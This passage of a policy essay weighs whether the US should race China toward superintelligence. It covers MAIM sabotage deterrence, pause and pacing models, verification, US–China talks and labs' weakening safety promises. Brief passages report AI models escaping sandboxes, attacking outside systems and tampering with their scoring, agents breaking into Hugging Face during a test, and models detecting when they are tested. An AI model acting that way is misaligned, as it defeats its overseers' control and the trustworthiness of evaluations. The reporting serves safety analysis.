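In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stop a bid for dominance. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run. If these failed, it could cut power to the data centre or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the site.

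The proposal is both a prediction that states will do this and a recommendation that they should make the arrangement stable. Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
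3. If so, America will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that threats and sabotage hold America back. This figure does not directly measure the chance of war. On the same figures, there is about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and America refuses to back down. This is the case that could lead to war, though some of those attacks might be no worse than a damaging computer virus.

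**Detection.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the scheme needs a level of capability that rivals can observe and interrupt in time. Rivals can easily see a large data centre, but not a better training method. If AI improves too suddenly, China may notice too late. If it improves slowly, America may never get a decisive advantage, and China won't need to attack. Delaney thinks a transition between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably give China time. But better methods and smaller training sites would gradually make sabotage less effective.

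Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI research becomes automated gradually, while a nuclear launch is a clear event. America could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without taking any single step that seemed worth a war. Defenders of deterrence reply that vague threats can work too. Russian pilots don't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot them down, but the possibility still makes them more careful. Small acts of sabotage could also show where China's limits were before anyone used missiles.

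Sabotage could lead to escalation if the targeted state retaliates with something worse, or if bad intelligence leads the attacker to hit the wrong data centre. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI makes computer systems much harder to hack, missiles may become the only threat left. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that security officials will understand the stakes, and that even America's allies would fear an AI project nobody could control. These points make it more likely that governments would act in time, but they give no reason to expect the other side to respond with restraint.

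A supporter of deterrence by sabotage might not want American labs to have perfect security, because a rival that can't spy on or disrupt a project by hacking may turn to force. A supporter of racing would want the labs to be as secure as possible. A security engineer who protects a model from Chinese spies therefore helps the US race but weakens this kind of deterrence.

Other researchers want to reduce the danger without threatening anyone. Geopolitics of AGI's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to survive a dangerous transition whoever is ahead, which would also give it less reason to strike first.

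### When would a rival attack?

A rival deciding whether to attack has to compare the danger of waiting with the cost of acting. In its simplest form, it attacks when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that waiting leads to permanent subordination, *L* is how bad that would be, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose permanent subordination costs 100 units, covert sabotage costs 5 and a missile strike costs 40. All these numbers are invented.

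| American lead | Chance of permanent subordination | Expected loss from waiting | Covert sabotage (cost 5) | Missile strike (cost 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 2 | No | No |
| Large, but reversible | 15% | 15 | Yes | No |
| About to become permanent | 60% | 60 | Yes | Yes |

A rival has little reason to attack over a small lead, but a large lead gives it a reason for sabotage, and a lead that is about to become permanent could make even a missile strike look rational. The danger is greatest just before the lead becomes permanent, because after that an attack no longer helps.

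The calculation assumes that an attack is certain to work. If it had only an even chance, the rival would avoid an average loss of 30 units in the last row, less than the 40 it would lose by launching a missile strike. Sabotage would still be worthwhile against a large lead, because half of 15 is more than the 5 the rival would lose by attempting it. Hardened or scattered data centres could therefore prevent a strike, but a rival that saw them being built might decide to act before they were finished. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, the extra loss from a strike might fall from 40 to 10, making even a large but reversible lead worth attacking.

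A rival would decide whether to attack based on its own estimate of *p*, which could be far from the truth. It won't attack over superintelligence if it thinks the idea is a fantasy, but it might attack if it believes boasts about permanent superiority, even false ones.

The leader can try to lower that estimate by promising restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which one state signals that it would respect the other's sovereignty, and the other then decides whether to attack before it is too late. If China saw an even chance that America would keep such a promise, the 60% in the last row would fall to 30%, and a missile strike would no longer be worthwhile. But a state can't easily make such a promise credible when nobody will be able to punish it for breaking it. Delaney suggests that America could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments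 and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. China would need some way to check this, and America might not want to give up the option.

A modest increase in the risk of war could cancel the benefit of racing, as could a modest increase in the risk of losing control of AI. With the same invented values for an American and a Chinese lead, about four extra percentage points of war risk would cancel the benefit if the war destroyed everything of value. Most wars would destroy less, so racing could add somewhat more risk and still be worthwhile.

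### Speed and visibility

Which side is right depends mainly on how fast an advantage becomes decisive and how clearly the rival can see it coming.

If advantages build up slowly, a lead of a year or two is unlikely to provoke a war, because China would still expect to catch up. So far it has responded to the American lead with copying, smuggled chips and rented data centres. These conditions best suit someone who wants a lead only to gain time for safety. They suit Aschenbrenner's plan much less, because the US couldn't force Beijing to accept American rules with a lead that never becomes decisive.

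A fast and visible change is the worst case for peace, because China would have a strong reason to act and perhaps only weeks to do it. If the change were fast but hidden, America might become dominant before anyone could respond, and the supporters of dominance would be right that it could avoid a war. But AI would then be improving at the speed that makes it hardest to control, and in too much secrecy for outsiders to check the work. Real projects would probably be partly visible, since satellites can photograph a data centre but the best model inside it may stay secret for months. A rival would then know that something important was happening but have to guess how far it had gone.

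The fourth premise, that seeking dominance does not provoke dangers that cancel the gain, is therefore fairly plausible for a limited lead but weak for a deliberate attempt to make the lead permanent. Anthropic's goal of a 12 to 24 month lead could fit either case, depending on how fast AI progresses. At the speed of the past few years, the lead would be large, but China could still hope to close it. If AI systems took over AI research and did several years of work in one year, Chinese leaders could see the same 12 months as their last chance to act.

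## Check whether slowing down or an agreement would do better

The fifth premise is that no slower course would be safer than racing. People often defend it by comparing a race with a complete American halt. Some politicians do want one, but the United States also has three milder options:

- It could adopt safety rules and continue at roughly its present speed.
- It could pace itself, which means spending some of its lead on slower development.
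- It could agree limits with China.

A supporter of racing has to think it better than all three, and the case against each is different.

### Safety rules at roughly the present speed

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the main safety rules then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a frontier model. These rules would make companies publish safety plans, test models for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. A 1% cost would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.9-fold. If each doubling of the advantage is worth 3.25 months, the lead would shrink by

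3.25 × log₂(10 / 9.9) ≈ 0.05 months

or about a day and a half.

The blogger Rohit Krishnan replied that direct cost is the wrong measure, because rules also take up time and attention and tend to grow once they exist. Krishnan is right that delay matters more than money. A rule that made every company wait a month before releasing a model would cost little to administer, but it would shorten the public lead by a month unless Chinese labs slowed down too. Alexander's estimate is therefore convincing for rules about testing and disclosure, which companies can follow while they keep building, but much less convincing for rules that make them wait.

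Amodei has proposed both ordinary regulation and something closer to pacing. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises his June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside testers would examine models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that might speed up the other three. In November Amodei added evaluators inside the labs, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait is closer to pacing because it would slow the work itself.

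The Trump administration has so far chosen a voluntary accord. Hindustan Times reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text describes four layers of checks: controls that track what a model can do and whether it is aligned, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

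The accord became slightly more concrete on 3 December, when the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will write those standards themselves. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast they may develop AI, so the accord should barely reduce America's lead. How much it adds to safety depends on whether a company would act on a bad audit result while its competitors kept developing AI.

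### Pacing within the lead

Amodei's September essay calls for slower growth in capabilities, without a halt, so that companies have time to make each model safe and outsiders have time to check. Amodei sets out three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outsiders the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its competitors do.
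2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally risky.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

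The first two steps don't need China's consent, but Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

Suppose America leads by seven months and drops to half speed, while China continues at full speed. China closes half a month of the gap every month, so the lead lasts 14 months. In that time America makes progress that would have taken seven months at full speed, so it gains seven extra months for safety work. If it dropped to quarter speed instead, the lead would run out sooner, but America would still gain seven months. However much it slows down, it can't gain more time than its original lead.

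That limit assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. But Chinese labs that copy American advances would probably slow down if they had fewer to copy. ChinaTalk made this argument in December 2026 and concluded that America could slow down and stay ahead more easily than many people think.

The same example shows why. Suppose half of China's progress depends on new American advances. If America drops to half speed, China drops to three-quarters speed. The gap now closes by only a quarter of a month every month, so the lead lasts 28 months and America gains 14 months instead of seven. If *G* is the lead and *d* is the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress, then

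time gained before the lead runs out = *G* / (1 − *d*)

The 50% share is invented. Estimates that drafting halves the gap measure how far behind China is, not how much it would slow down. Chinese labs would also have less to copy as they caught up, so *d* would fall over time and America would gain less than the formula implies.

Blocking distillation could also give America a similar amount of time. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American labs, so America could gain that much time even if China didn't slow down at all. But the benefits of blocking distillation and slowing down can't both be counted in full, because the better American companies become at stopping Chinese labs from copying, the less an American slowdown would hold those labs back.

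### Limits on inputs and delays before release

ChinaTalk compares two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits the inputs to AI development by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead substantially, but probably not eliminate it.

One reason is that compute has diminishing returns, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress. The table applies the earlier formula, starting from a sixteenfold American advantage. The gain from drafting is either a fixed number of months or a fixed share of the lead.

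| Compute America keeps | Advantage over China | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | None | 3.3 months |

America could therefore give up half its compute and still lead. Whether it could give up three-quarters depends on how drafting works. If November's restrictions on foreign data centres halved Chinese compute, America could halve its own without losing ground.

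It is harder to estimate how far restricting automated research would set America back. If AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, an American lab without them might quickly fall behind Chinese labs that continue to automate. This restriction would address the danger that worries Amodei most, but it is also the one that would set America back most if America adopted it alone.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test them. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese lab matches it in October. The American lab then decides to hold its next model for six months longer, until September. What happens to the lead depends on how much the Chinese lab needs the release:

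| Effect of the six-month delay on the Chinese lab | Chinese lab matches the model in | Gap since release | Gap since the model was finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | October | 1 month | 9 months |
| Three months | January | 4 months | 12 months |
| Six months | April | 7 months | 15 months |

The gap between the models customers can buy may shrink to almost nothing, but in all three cases the gap between the best models inside the labs stays the same or may grow. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors. If the loss were large enough to slow the American companies' research, the last column would overstate their lead.

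Delaying a release gives testers more time and other companies longer to repair their software. But it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. It also doesn't prevent accidents before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a later release date would not have stopped them.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Many people Qian met in Washington accepted the idea of pacing but wanted America to get further ahead first. They recommended tighter export controls and stronger defences against distillation, so that America could slow down later without worrying about China. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and their proposals implied that a larger lead was always better.

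Qian thinks the difficulty is partly psychological. People who fear losing the race can always point to something other than the gap between the best models, such as China's power stations, engineering graduates or popular open-weight models. A longer lead doesn't settle these fears, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason not to slow down.

President Trump's reaction in September supports this worry. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports his claim that America was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and possibly two years, which is about the lead that Anthropic wants. Trump gave this lead as a reason to keep going. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because China wanted to stop American progress. Most measurements put the lead lower, but his reasoning would apply equally if his estimate were correct.

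This doesn't show that pacing within the lead would fail. A government can use part of its lead without first deciding how large a lead would make it feel safe. With a seven-month lead, it could use three months for safety work and keep four in reserve. But it would have to choose those numbers in advance, because somebody will always be able to argue for one more month.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

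An agreement could gain more time than America's lead allows, but many people think it is impossible because each country would do better by cheating. Earlier game-theory papers argued that racing might instead be a trust dilemma, in which each country would do better by cooperating if it expected the other to cooperate too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for that to be true. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the conclusions from the formulas.

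Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A pause makes superintelligence completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both sides *C*. If one state wins safely, the other gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1.

A logistic contest function, which is an S-shaped curve, turns a lead into a chance of winning:

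chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its effective lead.

Take two equal rivals with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5 on average. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe:

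value of cheating = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) ≈ 0.70 − 0.12*C*

Cheating is therefore worse than pausing when *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, so pausing alone is worthwhile only when *C* is above about 8.9.

If *C* is below 1.6, both states race. If it is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, so a *C* of 1.6 means that the gap between catastrophe and defeat is 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory. A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone could easily put *C* above 1.6.

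The thresholds fall if winning matters less or is harder to predict:

| Case, with equal rivals | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

A clear lead can make a mutual pause harder to reach, which should worry people who want to negotiate from strength. Suppose one state in the first case has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than a rival gains by racing. If *C* is 2, the leader will pause even if the follower races. But the follower will pause only if *C* is above about 3.6, because it has just a 12% chance of winning if both pause. So the leader slows down and the follower tries to overtake, whereas two equal rivals with the same *C* could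 have agreed to stop.

A long lead could therefore make talks harder, contrary to what Anthropic expects. It makes a mutual pause more attractive to America but less attractive to China, since the pause would preserve China's disadvantage. America could offset this by promising to share the benefits. If losing safely were worth 0.4 to the follower instead of 0, its threshold would fall to about 1.7 and it would accept the pause.

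The model leaves out a lot. In it, each state decides only once, although a real government could pause for a few months and then reconsider. The race also ends when one side wins, but in reality the loser might keep building. And governments act on what they believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is rising, citing expert warnings, new government safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. Much of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, so we can learn little from it about how Trump or Xi sees the danger now.

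### When labs can hide their progress

Even without a treaty, two competitors might hold back because each fears setting off a race that ends badly for both. The economics paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) examines when this would work. It studies two companies that care only about profit, and suggests in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

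Each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, and can change it at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a slower, constant speed *g*. If the best model gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow at a rate α as its own models improve and fall at a rate β as its rival's improve.

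Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and find two thresholds for it:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), disaster is so unlikely that racing pays better, and the companies cannot keep pacing together.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing is so dangerous that it is no longer a stable outcome, but pacing is.
- Between the two, either outcome can last.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. Both companies would do better if both kept pace with safety, but they can still get stuck in a race. If the leader slowed down to let its rival catch up and the rival kept racing, the leader would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced all along. Even this small loss is enough to stop a company that cares only about profit from slowing down first.

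Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies that stay within safe limits then give up less growth. Safety work has this benefit no matter which company or country is ahead.

Hidden models make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a company's progress stays hidden from its rival until the company releases a model, after a lag *L*. A company that secretly returns to full speed can gain a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. If the lag is six months and safety research moves at half speed (*g* = 0.5), the lead equals three months of full-speed development. When the hazard is between the two thresholds, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough.

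Fudenberg and Koh's remedy is the same as Amodei's first step. Evaluators inside a company could report its progress before it released anything, which would shorten or remove the lag.

The result also shows a problem with delaying releases. If American labs hold finished models for an extra six months, rivals wait six months longer to learn what those labs can do. That may protect the lead, but it gives China reason to suspect that an apparent slowdown affects only releases. The suspicion would be reasonable, because American labs already keep strong models private for months. Longer delays are therefore compatible with mutual restraint only if outsiders trusted by China can inspect the American labs.

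### What the two sides would have to verify

The worse each side thinks a disaster would be, the less verification an agreement needs. As a rough guide, in the moratorium model with equal rivals, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that puts *C* at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is really pausing. A state that puts *C* at 4 needs to be only 31% sure.

What inspectors would have to see depends on the limit:

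**Release dates** are the easiest to check, since a company can't sell a model in secret. But to enforce a rule about the length of testing, inspectors also need to know when the company finished the model.

Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each side has, where they are and whether they are training a large model. Inspecting only data centres in China could miss a lot, because some chips are smuggled and others are rented abroad.

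**Unreleased models.** Inspectors would have to test models that a lab has built but not announced. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so inspectors would also want to examine the training process.

**A limit on automated research** may be the hardest to verify. A data centre running AI systems that do research can look the same from outside as one that serves customers, so inspectors would have to watch how a lab uses its own models.

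Each country would also worry that inspectors might steal the methods they were examining, so limits on large training runs are probably more realistic as a first agreement than limits on how labs do research. But limits on training runs would do less to restrain recursive self-improvement, because AI systems might find ways to build better models with the same computing power.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

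The US and China have started to talk about AI safety, but neither has agreed to slow down. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

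A working channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by mistake, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises this kind of case and calls a hotline a step in the right direction.

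Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American plans on 10 November. The United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, and would report serious incidents to each other directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet.

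Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether the two governments also held the separate AI dialogue they had planned for November.

Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to always involve people in major military decisions that use AI. That could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it wouldn't limit how capable AI systems become. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the same interview, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military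 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Trump's position is unclear. In September he rejected closer cooperation, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". In November he told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want America to fall into second place, as Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He seems willing to accept some safety rules and emergency contacts, as long as they don't slow American companies down.

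China's stated position is more favourable to cooperation but equally vague about limits. Khaleej Times reports that Xi called in the summer for human control of AI, as well as laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In these statements, China does not offer to cap the capabilities of its models or admit foreign inspectors. The statements would require little of China, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a moratorium.

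Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to allow talks. This is some evidence for Anthropic's view that a lead helps diplomacy. But Chan also thought a treaty like those limiting nuclear weapons was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Talks about test methods also fall far short of an agreement to stop.

Supporters of racing are therefore right that America can't count on an agreement soon. They have a weaker case against domestic rules and against slowing down without giving up the lead, since neither requires China's consent and the likely delay ranges from days to a few months. But as of December 2026, the American government has no plan to use any of its lead for safety, so any slowing depends on the companies.

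## Ask whether one company's lead serves safety

The American government has no plan to use the national lead for safety, so a great deal depends on what individual companies do. The sixth premise is that the company someone joins would use its own lead well. The claim that the United States should stay ahead of China doesn't imply that a particular company should stay ahead of its rivals, although people often argue as if it did.

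### The order among American labs

In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. Helping one American company can therefore change how the American companies rank without changing the country's lead over China.

Suppose three American labs will reach some level of ability in January, March and April, and the best Chinese lab will reach it in August whatever the Americans do. Only the first American lab counts towards the national lead.

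| Change | First American lab arrives | Lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| None | January | 7 months |
| Second lab speeds up by one month | January | 7 months |
| Second lab speeds up by three months | December | 8 months |
| First lab speeds up by one month | December | 8 months |
| First lab closes | March | 5 months |

An engineer who joins the second lab may add nothing to America's lead, even if the work goes very well. If the leading lab paused for two months, America's lead would shrink from seven months to five. A longer pause wouldn't shrink it further, because the second American lab would still arrive in March. The first company to overtake the leader would therefore be American, so the risk of being overtaken is a good safety reason to refuse a longer pause only if that company is less careful.

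Someone who joins a particular company for safety reasons therefore has to believe that it would use its lead to proceed more cautiously or would make its competitors more careful.

### The race to the top

Amodei mostly relies on the second of these reasons, the race to the top, in which the company shows that a precaution is practical and market pressure then pushes its competitors to copy it. He says a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

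The simplest way to influence competitors is to publish safety research. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 training tasks that its models had cheated on, or could have cheated on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in simulations this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its scoring. The model did not behave nearly as badly before this training. Any lab can use the result to decide which of its training tasks to fix.

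Recruitment gives competitors a selfish reason to adopt responsible practices. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei, its chief executive, asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is describing his own strategy, and nobody outside the company has measured how often it works. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits value.

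Voluntary practices can also influence the law. Anthropic thinks frameworks like its own helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, which call on developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislation matters because it also binds companies that would not have adopted these practices voluntarily.

None of these mechanisms requires the careful company to be first, and Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. He also concedes that leading has a drawback: "being ahead also accelerates the field". For someone considering capabilities work, the important question is how much influence the company would gain by moving from second to first.

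Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's example cuts the risk from the whole industry by 15% when the company is second and by 20% when it is first. Being first is then worthwhile only if the extra acceleration raises the risk by less than about 6%, because 0.85 / 0.80 ≈ 1.06. If the company had no influence from second place, being first would be worthwhile even if it raised the risk by almost 25%.

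Anthropic has sometimes talked as if a company in second place were useless for safety. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. If he is right, competitors could copy everything Anthropic does and still not be safe. Anthropic received a D+ for existential safety in July, which gives some support to this worry.

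### Practices that have spread

The clearest success of the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies introduced filters like Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests. Anthropic wasn't the leading company in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model, so this is evidence that a company can start a race to the top without being in the lead.

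In a more recent example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The practice spread quickly, but in a weaker form than Amodei had proposed.

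Other companies can also set the example. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work because its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited both pauses to an open letter calling for slower development, which many Anthropic employees had signed. If they were right, the pauses came from staff pressure at several companies, not from one company's lead.

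### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Competition has also weakened promises, including Anthropic's most important one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It gave three reasons: tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful developers would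 set the pace.

Some promises to delay remain. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines in two ways. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. What Anthropic promises depends on its competitors:

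| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
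| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No specific promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The first row is a written promise to use a lead for safety, as supporters of the sixth premise want. But it applies only if Anthropic is well ahead of everyone, including OpenAI and Google. When American companies are a few months apart, Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Most people who join for safety worry about the situation in the last row, which leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

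Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is plausible but unproven. In Gan's model, a catastrophe still became less likely when one of three identical labs nearly halted. A pause by an unusually careful lab could do less good, because the remaining labs would be less careful. It would do harm only if the loss of that lab's safety research and influence outweighed the benefit of a slower race.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to admit limits than to keep promises it won't follow, but warns that competitors may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The companies copied one another's frameworks, but this has not preserved the promise to pause unilaterally, which would matter most in a close race.

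### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI once made an even stronger promise. In its 2018 charter, it said that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was concerned that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

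OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This addressed the main problem with a close race, because two companies that join forces no longer have to fear each other. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough to AGI. The promise was also better suited to a race with one clear leader, because when three companies are nearly level, each can reasonably say that it isn't the one that should stop.

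Euronews (2026) reports that the promise is missing from the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026. Earlier that month, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people "do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. This is a serious objection to the promise, since helping one project finish first would concentrate power in that project. But sharing AI widely doesn't give the companies more time for safety.

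Other limits disappeared at about the same time. A clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI appears to have ended on 27 April (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had already removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). A mission statement is weak evidence of how engineers work. But someone who joins OpenAI expecting it to step aside for a safer competitor can no longer rely on its current principles.

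### How Anthropic has used its lead

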